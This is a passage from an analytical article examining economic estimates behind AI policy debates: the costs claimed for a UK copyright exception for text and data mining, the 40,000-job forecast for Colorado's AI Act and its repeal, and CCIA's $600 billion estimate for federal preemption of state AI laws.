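Technology companies had already paid for a narrower estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), their trade association, commissioned Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which covers investment in a single year. The calculation for AI has three steps:

1. Global AI investment reaches $320 billion in 2025, and Britain gets its usual 2%, or $6.4 billion.
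2. About two-thirds of that, $4.3 billion (£3.2 billion), is sensitive to the copyright rule.
3. With an exception, Britain gets all $4.3 billion. Without one, the sensitive investment either stays at its 2024 level of $3.2 billion or falls 40% below it, to $1.9 billion.

The loss is therefore $1.1–2.4 billion (£0.8–1.8 billion). Europe Economics correctly expressed this as 17–38% of Britain's total AI investment of $6.4 billion, but it is about 26–56% of the sensitive investment.

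The low end of the range comes entirely from the growth rate. Europe Economics inferred that global investment was growing by 36% a year from a 2021 figure in Stanford University's AI Index and a 2025 figure in a newspaper report. If British investment stays flat while the world market grows by 36%, Britain ends up about 26% below its usual share, whatever the cause. Europe Economics assumes that the cause would be copyright.

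The 40% drop at the high end comes from a survey of 500 developers, investors and others in British AI. They estimated what proportion of AI tasks would stay in Britain without legal protections for text and data mining, and the average answer was about 60%. They were first told that developers in this situation would be unable to train on public data without risking a breach of copyright law. This wording steers people towards predicting a large loss, and many respondents would benefit from an exception. Their answers are opinions about a hypothetical, though they know the industry and may be right.

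The survey is also puzzling because it described the situation Britain is already in. Europe Economics explained this by arguing that companies have invested because they expect an exception eventually, and that a formal refusal would make some of them leave. This is possible, but nobody has measured how much investment depends on that expectation. The report also came out in June 2025, when half of the year it covers had passed and Parliament had no bill for an exception before it, so the gain in 2025 was no longer attainable.

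The firm checked its result against two older studies of how copyright rulings affected venture capital for cloud computing. An American ruling in 2008 that favoured technology companies had raised investment by $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. The firm adjusted this for the size of the British economy, growth since 2011 and kinds of investment other than venture capital, and got $1.4–2.5 billion a year, close to its own range. But the adjustment for growth multiplies the result by 8.2, and the assumption that venture capital is a fifth of all investment multiplies it by another five. The same method applied to restrictive rulings in France and Germany gave $575 million, about half the low end of the range. The check supports an effect of hundreds of millions of dollars or more but cannot narrow it much further.

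### The European version

In June 2026 the Danish firm Implement Consulting Group published a study for Google and CCIA Europe. Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, projected that generative AI could add €1,650 billion a year to the EU economy after ten years, and that restricting commercial mining would put €600 billion of it at risk. Most of the total, €1,200 billion, comes from companies adopting AI. The loss has four parts:

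| Part of the loss | € billion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption | 175 | An assumed delay of one year |
| Less powerful AI | 275 | A fall in one model's test score |
| Weaker research | 90 | Both of the above, applied to research |
| Less AI production in Europe | 60 | Fewer European models and applications |

Public First calls a one-year delay conservative, but its calculation doesn't tie the delay to any particular copyright rule. Public First reports that major AI products have reached Europe between four months and more than a year late. The EU already has a commercial exception, so other causes must explain those delays. This evidence also weakens Public First's assumption that copyright licensing would make Britain wait longer than the EU.

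The label "per year" also makes a delay look more costly over time than it is. The €175 billion is the gap in the tenth year, and it would eventually shrink to zero because an economy that adopts AI a year late catches up once adoption levels off.

The €275 billion figure starts from an experiment by researchers on Apertus, a Swiss project. They fine-tuned the same small model on two versions of a dataset, one of which left out material whose licence was too restrictive. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 0.51 with the full version and 0.25 with the filtered one. It scored 0.33 with another openly licensed dataset. Thelle and colleagues acknowledge that the filter made almost no difference on simpler tasks.

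The paper's chart labels the two models as trained "with TDM" and "without TDM", but both had the same initial training and differed only in their fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that licence filtering can badly damage a small model's reasoning, but not how much worse the leading commercial models would be or whether Europeans would have to use the damaged ones. American developers would still train on the full data, and Europeans would lose access to their models only if the EU applied its rules to models trained elsewhere or if developers chose to stay out of Europe. The paper discusses that possibility, and the €275 billion estimate depends on it.

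Thelle and colleagues report that their average productivity gain falls from 0.8% a year to about 0.35% after subtracting growth that other technology would have brought anyway. The €1,200 billion total uses the higher rate. At the lower rate, adoption would add a little over €500 billion. If delay and weaker models reduced that gain by the same proportion, the loss would be about €200 billion instead of €450 billion.

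The authors attribute €425 billion of the loss jointly to mandatory licensing, excessive transparency duties and unworkable opt-outs. They do not divide this figure among the three, so a legislator considering only a transparency duty cannot tell what it would cost. They attribute the remaining €175 billion to uncertainty about the rules, which they think debate alone can create, and they suggest that part of this loss may already have happened. If so, keeping the current law would not recover that part.

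The three studies do not agree about the EU's rule, which combines an exception with an opt-out. Thelle and colleagues write that it already supports the full potential gains from AI adoption, whereas Public First counts Britain matching it as a loss of £60 billion.

| Study | What it projects | Rule that brings the full gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | British GDP from AI in 2035 | Broad exception, no opt-out | 43% |
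| Europe Economics | British AI investment in 2025 | An effective commercial exception | 38% |
| Thelle and colleagues | EU gain from generative AI after ten years | The EU's existing exception | 36% |

In each study, the full gain comes from a rule that technology companies were asking for in that place. Because those rules differ, the percentages are losses from different starting points and cannot be used to compare Britain's options with Europe's. The match with the companies' requests does not prove that the consultants adjusted their results, since a client may favour a rule because it is better.

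### The publishers' review and CCIA's reply

Three publishing bodies commissioned the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review the British studies by Public First and Europe Economics, along with one by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. One of the three, the News Media Association, published a summary, *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’*. The trade association CCIA replied in *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026).

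The reviewers objected that all three studies treat copyright as the main constraint on AI and ignore skills, computing capacity, energy and land. CCIA called this untrue, pointing out that Public First and Europe Economics began with existing activity, which already reflects high energy prices and every other obstacle, and that neither predicted AI would vanish without an exception. That is a fair reply to the claim that the studies ignore other barriers, but the projected gains still depend on those barriers not limiting growth later. Europe Economics assumed that with an exception Britain would keep its 2% share of a market growing by 36% a year, which would require much more electricity and computing capacity. The Centre for British Progress openly assumed that the government would remove other constraints, so its result is the combined effect of an exception and those reforms.

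None of the studies estimates how much creators would lose from an exception, and the News Media Association pointed to the creative industries' £146 billion of GVA. CCIA replied that the studies were designed to measure specific effects and that the government should combine them with other evidence. That is a fair defence of Europe Economics, which estimated only investment, but not of Public First, which concluded that an exception is in the best interests of the whole British economy, a claim that can't be supported without counting the losses. The £146 billion is also too high as a measure of what creators could lose, because £62 billion of it comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Only some of the remaining £84 billion would be at risk.

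The reviewers also complained that the studies fall short of the Treasury's Green Book and do not demonstrate a market failure. CCIA is right that the Green Book is guidance for officials and does not bind outside researchers. Ministers do have to follow it, so market failure still matters to them. The UK government found several failures in this market, most of which hurt copyright owners: people can copy online works without paying, and owners cannot find out who has used their work. These are better arguments for transparency than for a broad exception.

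The reviewers wrote that the studies assume, without evidence, that licensing cannot grow to meet demand. This is true of the Europe Economics study, which called large-scale training infeasible if developers need permission from every copyright owner. CCIA replied that every deal the reviewers cited involved an American organisation, so licensing is growing in a country where courts have accepted some unlicensed training as fair use. An exception therefore does not destroy the market for licences.

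The American example is only partly reassuring, however. Most of the announced deals appear to cover private or restricted material, which developers can't collect from the web. Some followed lawsuits, and American courts have not settled how far fair use extends. A clear British exception would remove the legal risk that makes some developers pay. But the publishers have not shown that licences could cover enough material for a leading model. According to Thelle and colleagues, the largest dataset of freely licensed or uncopyrighted material has about 3 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process, while strong recent open models use 12–15 trillion.

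The reviewers asked how the law can be blocking investment when companies are plainly investing. CCIA sees no contradiction, because companies differ in how much they depend on mining and many are waiting to see what the government decides. That reasoning is logically sound, but the estimated size of the effect still depends on the survey answers discussed above. CCIA also misreported its own study by writing that investment related to mining would be 17–38% lower, when those percentages are for all AI investment.

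The reviewers make the stronger case on the main question, whether the studies show a net gain for Britain. But they do not estimate the net effect themselves, so their review gives ministers no reason to think it would be negative.

### What the government could estimate

The UK government's impact assessment, published in March 2026, does not estimate costs and benefits in money. It also names no preferred option, although the government had previously preferred Option 3. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarised the accompanying report as a decision to monitor the licensing market for now instead of regulating it.

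Officials estimated the size of the creative industries, the AI sector and the gain from AI adoption, among other things a rule might affect. They did not estimate how much any option would change these totals. They projected that the AI sector could contribute £20–90 billion of gross value added (GVA) in 2030. They also judged that Option 2 would help AI companies most and would probably reduce creators' licence income, while Option 1 might raise that income but could drive some AI models out of the British market.

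The effect of an exception on training depends on other barriers. Officials knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. They thought copyright law was likely to be one obstacle, and also named computing capacity and energy costs. Britain's share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Copyright law cannot easily explain that fall, because it became slightly more permissive in 2014. In a survey of British AI start-ups, about a third were considering moving abroad. More than a quarter gave better funding and larger markets as the reason, and just over a tenth mentioned regulation.

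Copyright appears to have a small effect on AI adoption. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, 3% of companies said that regulation was preventing or delaying their use of AI, and 37% of those named copyright risk, or about 1% of all companies. In other surveys, more businesses cited regulation as a barrier. In one by the government's technology department, 28% said that regulation prevented them from adopting AI, though this includes data protection and other rules.

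Officials could have used the 1% to make a rough estimate. In their middle projection, 19.2% of companies use AI intensively in 2030 and the gain is £117 billion. If removing copyright risk raised adoption by one percentage point, the same formula would add about £6 billion a year. This estimate is crude because a few large companies could matter more than thousands of small ones, and because it leaves out any improvement in the tools. Adoption would have to fall from 19.2% to about 11% for the formula to give a 43% smaller gain.

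Officials had good reasons to stop short of a full calculation. The effect on creators depends on which of the officials' two counterfactuals for the licensing market is correct, and companies rarely publish the terms of their licences. There is also little evidence on how licensing costs under Option 1 would compare with what AI developers earn in Britain, so nobody can say which developers would leave. Meta withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but officials noted that developers had not withdrawn their models in response to the EU's transparency rules.

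The government promised a full assessment if it proposes legislation, and has commissioned research on licensing and on how copyright affects AI companies. But it left the two sides to supply the published numbers, which weakens its position. Even an illustrative range, with each assumption stated, would have shown that the plausible effect of an exception on adoption is much smaller than £220 billion.

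### The culture department's unpublished study

Another official study, which does contain numbers, compares the four options over the decade to 2035. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport commissioned it from consultants in 2025. The economist Ruth Towse, who had a minor role in the work, describes it in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*. The department considered the results sensitive, had not published them when she wrote, and asked her not to reveal the conclusions.

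She gives only the broad outline. Stronger protection for the creative industries meant slower projected economic growth, because the consultants expected AI to grow faster than those industries and to contribute more by 2035. They stressed that the results were very uncertain. In a consumer survey they commissioned, people preferred creative work by humans to work by AI. If that preference lasts, AI products will replace less human work than a projection based only on the technology would suggest.

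Towse doubts that the method suits the problem. Statisticians have tracked the creative industries for more than 20 years, but the data on AI companies are much newer. She also objects to treating the creative industries as a single block, since publishing and crafts face very different risks. She adds that researchers know little about how copyright affects what most creators earn. Officials reached their £20–90 billion projection for the AI sector by applying growth rates of 10–40% a year to its size in 2024. They drew those rates from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones, so Towse is mistaken when she writes that they extrapolated from two years of data.

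Her broader worry about the growth rate is justified. If the AI sector grew by 10% a year until 2035, its GVA would rise by about £22 billion, well below the £60 billion that officials project for the creative industries on past trends. At 40% a year, it would rise by more than £460 billion. A comparison of the two sectors' growth could therefore favour either side, depending on which rate the consultants chose.

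## Colorado's AI Act and the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs

Economists estimated the cost of Colorado's AI law after the legislature had passed it, so readers can compare their estimate with the duties in the text. The consultants in the British case had to guess the copyright rule because ministers have not yet chosen one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, as Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024) reported in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

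The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers later postponed it to 30 June. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise, forecast that the Act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030.

### What the law required

The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an organisation's use of AI results in unlawful treatment that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about a person's access to education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. These included systems that scored loan applicants, but not spreadsheets or spam filters unless they played a substantial part in such a decision.

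Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. They also had to give customers documentation on each system's training data, testing and limitations, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered. If a developer learned that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

Organisations that used the systems, which the Act called deployers, had to:

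- run a risk-management programme;
- assess the impact of their systems every year, and again after any substantial change;
- tell people before using AI to help make a decision about them;
- explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

Deployers with fewer than 50 staff could generally skip the first two duties if they did not train the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and it gave individuals no new right to sue.

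### A 1% rise in costs

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), the institute's report, estimates the effects on deployers and developers separately. For deployers, it assumes that the Act would raise production costs by 1% in financial services, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. With that increase, a regional economic model from the company REMI projects that Colorado would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and over $4 billion less GDP in 2030 than it would without the Act.

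The 40,000 figure is the difference in jobs between two scenarios for Colorado's economy in a single year, not a number of annual layoffs. The lost GDP equals about seven weeks of the model's projected growth for 2026. The job figure looks more serious, at nearly twice the 22,100 jobs that Colorado added in 2024.

Young and colleagues said they chose 1% because they wanted a conservative figure, had little data, and wanted to show that even a minimal cost could do significant economic harm. None of these reasons is evidence that costs would rise by 1%. The third is a reasonable purpose for an illustration, but the report's key findings present the result as what the law "would cause".

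### What a regional model does with its input

Regional models start from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. If a hospital group produces less, its suppliers and their suppliers sell less, which economists call the indirect effect. The induced effect is the drop in local spending by staff who lose pay.

REMI adds equations for how prices and people respond over time. REMI's *Model Equations* (2017) covers consumer prices, house prices, pay, market shares and the prices that might lead people to move into or out of a region. When a user raises production costs, the effects spread in roughly this order:

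1. Firms in the affected industries raise their prices or accept lower profits.
2. Some customers switch to firms in other states, so Colorado's market share falls.
3. Colorado firms produce less and employ fewer people, and their suppliers and local shops lose sales.
4. Pay and house prices adjust, and some people leave the state.

The model repeats these steps year by year and compares the result with a baseline forecast in which costs do not rise. REMI (2017) describes a version of this method for energy policy, in which a separate energy model first calculates inputs such as fuel prices. For the Colorado Act, no separate model calculated the 1%.

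REMI's equations contain nothing about AI or discrimination, and a 1% cost increase from a new tax, entered the same way, would also have produced a forecast of about 40,000 lost jobs. The model can help estimate how higher costs affect jobs, but the law's effect on costs is entirely an input assumption.

The institute sometimes explained the model's output as if the model included the law itself. In the insurance run, GDP rises slightly in 2026 before falling, and Young and colleagues suggested that this was because companies would buy more insurance to comply with the Act. But the only change they described in that run was an increase in insurers' costs, which would not add demand for insurance. The early rise probably comes from how the model adjusts to higher costs.

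The loss of market share in step 2 is also questionable for this law. The Act protected Colorado residents and applied to any company doing business in the state. A Texas software firm selling a hiring tool to Denver employers would have had the same duties as a Denver firm, and the Denver firm could not have escaped them by moving to Texas. Compliance costs hurt local firms less when their outside competitors bear them too. Colorado companies could still have lost sales elsewhere if they had spread those costs over all their customers.

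### The narrower costing of human resources

Young and colleagues also estimated what the Act would cost employers who use AI in hiring, promotion and other staff decisions. They started from the research firm Gartner's estimate that companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee each year on human resources, of which 8.4%, or about $236, goes to technology. They assumed that the Act would raise this technology spending by 5% to 10%, or about $12 to $24 per employee, for a direct cost of $49.7–99.4 million a year across the state.

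With the upper figure, REMI projected 1,290 fewer jobs and $79 million less GDP in 2026, and 1,480 fewer jobs and $171 million less GDP in 2030. The projected GDP loss in 2030 is larger than the direct cost because suppliers and shops also lose sales, and because some of the damage to competitiveness builds up over the years.

This cost estimate at least starts from something companies spend. The 10% figure has a weaker basis. Young and colleagues linked it to a study that found that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models. That study estimated how much work AI could affect, not what an employer would pay to comply with a law.

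### How much money is 1%?

The report does not give the 1% increase in dollars, but the human-resources run allows a rough estimate. In that run, $99.4 million of extra cost leads to 1,480 fewer jobs and $171 million less GDP in 2030. If the model responds in proportion, a loss of 40,000 jobs and $4 billion of GDP implies extra costs of about $2.3–2.7 billion a year, around 25 times the human-resources figure.

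California officials estimated the cost of a similar duty, the risk assessments required by the state's privacy rules, by counting hours of work. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes their method. After talking to people in the industry, the officials estimated that each firm would need 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. In their middle scenario, the total is $177 million, for a state economy about seven times the size of Colorado's.

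At that price, $2.5 billion would pay for risk assessments at about 370,000 firms, compared with the 52,326 businesses that California's privacy law covers. Colorado's Act also required notices, explanations and appeals, so the cost per firm would have been higher. The US Chamber of Commerce puts the cost to a small business of California's AI, privacy and cybersecurity rules together at $16,000 a year. Even at that cost, the money would cover more than 150,000 firms, many times the number of Colorado employers with 50 or more staff, which had all of the Act's duties.

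Most of the $2.5 billion would therefore have to come from AI that companies decided not to use. Young and colleagues did expect the Act to slow the adoption of productivity-enhancing tools. A 1% rise in costs has about the same effect as a 1% fall in multifactor productivity, so the Act's effect can be compared with projections of AI's total gain. Acemoglu estimated that gain at 0.66% over ten years for the whole US economy, which would make the loss to these sectors from the Act larger than the average industry's gain from AI. With the more generous inputs that match the OECD's range for Britain, the gain is 2.7% to 9%, and 1% would be roughly a ninth to a third of it.

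The Act did not ban any use of AI, and it covered only decisions about individuals in eight areas. The institute's own report states that most job-related tasks would be unaffected. A loss of 40,000 jobs would still have been possible if companies had abandoned a lot of AI out of caution, and the savings at stake are growing as AI improves.

### Who would have paid?

Young and colleagues applied the full 1% to sectors where the Act gave many companies partial or complete relief.

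| Sector | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Relief for the sector in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 13,300 | Some AI recommendations that a provider must act on |
| Real estate | 11,000 | None for landlords or agents |
| Financial services | 10,000 | Banks and credit unions already under equivalent AI rules |
| Insurance | 2,600 | Insurers already under the state's insurance rules on discrimination |
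| Education | 1,440 | None |
| Legal services | 1,000 | None |

The six results add up to about 39,300, which appears to be the source of the 40,000 figure. About two-thirds of the jobs are in health care, financial services and insurance. An insurer that met the existing state rules automatically complied with the Act, so its compliance costs should not count against the new law. Banks had to show that their regulators' requirements were at least as strict as the Act's, and lawyers found the exemptions hard to interpret, so banks would still have had some costs, though lower ones.

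The report's list of affected tasks also includes several doubtful ones, such as teachers using audio-visual aids, estate agents looking for buyers and insurance clerks copying data into worksheets. None of these involves a decision about anyone's access to a service. If the report had assumed costs of 0.1%, a tenth of the figure it used, its model would have projected a loss of about 4,000 jobs.

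### From 328 jobs to 30,359

For AI developers, the institute produced three estimates, and the largest is more than 90 times the smallest. The first takes a result from a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that venture capital deals fell by at least 17% relative to the United States. Young and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. The model expected Colorado's GDP to grow by $28 billion in 2026.
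2. Venture capital in Colorado is worth $10,426 for every $1 million of GDP, so this growth would bring $292 million of new venture capital.
3. A 17% cut would remove about $50 million of that.

They ran the lost investment through REMI, which projected 328 fewer jobs and $61 million less GDP in 2030. For a second estimate, which they called more likely, they replaced the 17% with 39.6%, the same study's figure for the fall in the amount raised per deal. This projected 764 fewer jobs and $143 million less GDP. The job loss rises exactly in proportion to the input, which supports the rough estimate of $2.3–2.7 billion above.

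These two figures may be too low by the institute's own reasoning. The European study measured a fall in all deals, but Young and colleagues applied the percentage only to the growth in venture capital. Colorado's GDP is about $550 billion, so applying 17% to all of its venture capital would give roughly 6,400 fewer jobs, and 39.6% would give about 15,000. It is unclear whether a European data law is a good guide to the effects of a Colorado law on high-risk decisions.

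The third estimate leaves out venture capital. Technology companies account for about a fifth of Colorado's GDP, and the institute assumed that the Act would cut the sector's contribution to growth by 40%. This gives 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less GDP in 2030. The 40% is the venture capital figure rounded up, but the European study behind that figure did not measure the growth of the technology sector. Start-ups raising 40% less per deal would not necessarily make the whole sector grow 40% less, because established companies pay for most of their growth from sales and borrowing, and many technology companies do not make systems that decide who gets a loan or a job.

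The report's key findings give only the third estimate for developers, that losses "could reach as high as 30,359". They omit the figure of 764, which the report describes as more likely than its minimum. The summary also gives $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the body of the report gives that figure for lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion.

### How the figures travelled

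In November 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted a single federal framework instead of differing state laws, used the institute's work to estimate a national cost. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, repeated the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs and added two estimates of their own from a REMI model.

In the first, rules like Colorado's would slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% across the country and lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs. A change that small in one kind of investment could hardly eliminate so many jobs. The institute's input was 17%, or 0.17 as a fraction, so the percentage sign may be a mistake.

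Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "also projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". They calculated that a national decline of that size could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030.

The institute did model a 1% loss of productivity, but only as a hypothetical. Near the end of the report, in a review of other studies, Young and colleagues worked out what would happen "if this were to occur across Colorado". They took the 1% from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and noted that it was an assumption. The think tank, writing about Florida, also said it "assumed" businesses would become 1% less efficient under strict AI rules. The Chamber was therefore wrong to present the result as a projection of what Colorado's law would do, since none of the three had measured any loss of productivity.

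Young and colleagues defended the size of the assumption by comparing it with estimates that AI would add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. Those estimates are for AI's whole contribution, so taking the loss from the same range means assuming that a law could cancel most or all of a typical year's gain, even in companies that the law did not cover.

The choice of model matters as much as the assumption. The James Madison Institute used a different model, added a further productivity loss for individual workers, especially high earners, and projected that Florida would lose $38 billion a year, nearly 2% of its output. The Chamber's $53.7 billion is less than 0.2% of American GDP. One reason for the difference is that in the REMI model, firms whose workers become less productive at first hire more of them to maintain output. Young and colleagues gave this explanation for the early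 job gains in their own run. The losses come later, as business moves to more productive places.

A state can also lose jobs without the country losing them. If a Colorado company loses a customer to a firm in Utah, Colorado is poorer but the United States may not be. The Chamber ran a national model rather than multiplying Colorado's losses by fifty, but its readers could easily take the state and national figures as the same kind of loss.

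*Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, an opinion article that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce promoted in 2026, also repeated the largest developer estimate. It cited "one estimate" that the law had put $5.5 billion of GDP and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. That wording is accurate, but it leaves out the two much smaller estimates.

### The case for the estimate and what it omits

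A count of staff hours misses some of the cost of compliance. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the cost of AI regulation includes the output that companies forgo and, in the long run, the products that never appear. For example, a hospital might drop a useful scheduling tool because its lawyers cannot tell whether the law covers it. An estimate based on staff hours would leave out that loss, and adding a percentage to production costs is one crude way to allow for it. The Chamber also reported that a third of small business owners would scale down their use of AI under rules like Colorado's or California's, and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. The owners were answering a hypothetical question, but their answers suggest that such rules would have some effect on adoption.

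The economists could have handled their uncertainty better by running the model at several cost levels, such as 0.05%, 0.25% and 1%, and explaining what each would mean for a typical company. They did something similar for developers, modeling reductions of 5%, 10% and 15% in AI job growth, but used a single figure for deployers.

The forecast's larger omission is the Act's benefits. Young and colleagues acknowledged that they generally did not address the effects on consumers. The Act was meant to help people whom a faulty or biased system would otherwise have refused a job, a flat or a loan. Some of the benefits would have appeared in GDP, for example when an employer hired a better candidate whom its software had wrongly rejected, but others, such as fair treatment and the chance to correct a mistake, would not. A forecast that leaves out the benefits can only show a loss. However, nobody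 has estimated their size, so they cannot be compared with the $4 billion.

Some of the compliance cost would also have been income for lawyers, auditors and software firms, many of them in Colorado. The institute nevertheless projected more than 1,000 lost jobs from the legal services run, because that run raised law firms' costs and added no new clients.

### Repeal before the first day

On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it. The Senate had given the bill final approval by 34 votes to 1, and the House had passed it by 57 to 6. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), applies from January 2027.

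The new law drops the duties that probably cost the most, including annual impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask to correct their data and have a human reconsider. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that people deserve to know the criteria behind unfavourable decisions and that the rules should not be burdensome for business.

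The new law is broader in some respects. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it removes the exemption for banks, narrows the one for health care and covers simpler kinds of software. It also stops developers and deployers from using contracts to pass on their liability for discrimination, so the firm's lawyers expect many companies to keep testing their systems and maintaining the kind of controls the old Act required. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), gives more weight to the relief, describing the new law as simpler and free of many of the old one's more onerous requirements.

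Because the 2024 Act never applied, nobody will be able to compare the forecast for 2030 with an economy that had it. The smaller estimates would have been hard to check anyway, since 1,480 jobs is about 7% of the state's job growth in 2024, a weak year. A loss of 40,000 might have shown up in a careful comparison with similar states. Researchers could still study whether companies changed their plans between the signing and the repeal. The article that the Colorado Chamber promoted cites a report in which the chamber's foundation said the law helped start an exodus of technology companies. Such changes would be an effect of expecting the law, whereas the institute modelled the cost of complying with it.

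Supporters of the repeal also cannot claim that it saved 40,000 jobs, even if they accept the 1%. The institute compared the old Act with having no such law, but Colorado replaced the Act with another law that has its own costs, including for banks that the old Act exempted. The number of jobs saved is the difference between the losses under the two laws, and the institute forecast losses only under the old Act.

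## A US federal override of state AI laws and its $600 billion

Colorado's legislators replaced their own AI law, but Congress could override such laws in every state at once through a federal law, which is called preemption. The best-known estimate of its value is CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the trade association's chief economist, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, with $561 billion coming from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper contracts. The $561 billion is the tax on everything AI would add to the American economy in one projection, whether or not Congress overrides any state laws.

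### Where the proposals stand

Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which states may exceed. Federal standards generally work as a floor, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers. Congress can also block state regulation without replacing it with a federal rule.

House Republicans tried that last approach in 2025. On 22 May the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214 that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with an exemption for criminal laws, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The ban would have made more than 20 laws unenforceable in California alone, as The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) reported. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that year House Republicans failed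 to add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. CCIA published its estimate during that second attempt.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's 2024 Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of these is a statute.

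The leading bill in Congress is much narrower than the 2025 ban. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for the companies and people that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January.

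### How CCIA reached $561 billion

Wagener started with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He then took three steps:

1. He applied the 1.5% to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection of GDP in 2035, about $44 trillion, which gives roughly $660 billion.
2. He spread the gain evenly, so that AI adds 0.15% to GDP in 2026, 0.3% in 2027 and so on. The extra output over ten years totals about $3.2 trillion.
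3. He multiplied each year's extra output by 17.3%, the average share of GDP that the federal government has collected in the past.

| Year | CBO baseline GDP ($ billion) | GDP "with federal preemption" ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) | Federal revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31,341 | 31,388 | 47 | 8 |
| 2030 | 36,394 | 36,666 | 272 | 47 |
| 2035 | 43,936 | 44,595 | 659 | 114 |
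| All ten years | | | about 3,240 | 561 |

Wagener's arithmetic is correct, but he mislabelled the third column. The gap between the two GDP columns is Penn Wharton's projection of what AI adds, and he labelled it as what preemption adds. His calculation therefore implies that if Congress does not act, AI will add nothing to output before 2036.

Wagener claimed less than this, writing that without preemption, slower adoption would push "most of the domestic benefits" beyond the ten-year window. If only most of the benefits depend on preemption, the revenue that depends on it must be less than $561 billion.

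AI has also been spreading without preemption. The share of American firms that use AI to produce goods and services rose from less than 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the three years to early 2026, the share of businesses with paid AI subscriptions rose from 7% to 45%.

Wagener's earlier estimate for the same policy, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), put the savings at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion of tax revenue. He took a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, valued that at $120 billion a year, and multiplied by ten. But a higher growth rate adds more output each year than the last, as in the British government's "average £47bn", so the extra output over ten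 years would be closer to $6.6 trillion than his $1.2 trillion, and the revenue about $1.1 trillion. By November his estimate of the savings had more than doubled, though he had switched to a projection of AI's gain less than half as large. Neither estimate included a new measurement of what state laws cost.

### What Penn Wharton assumed about state law

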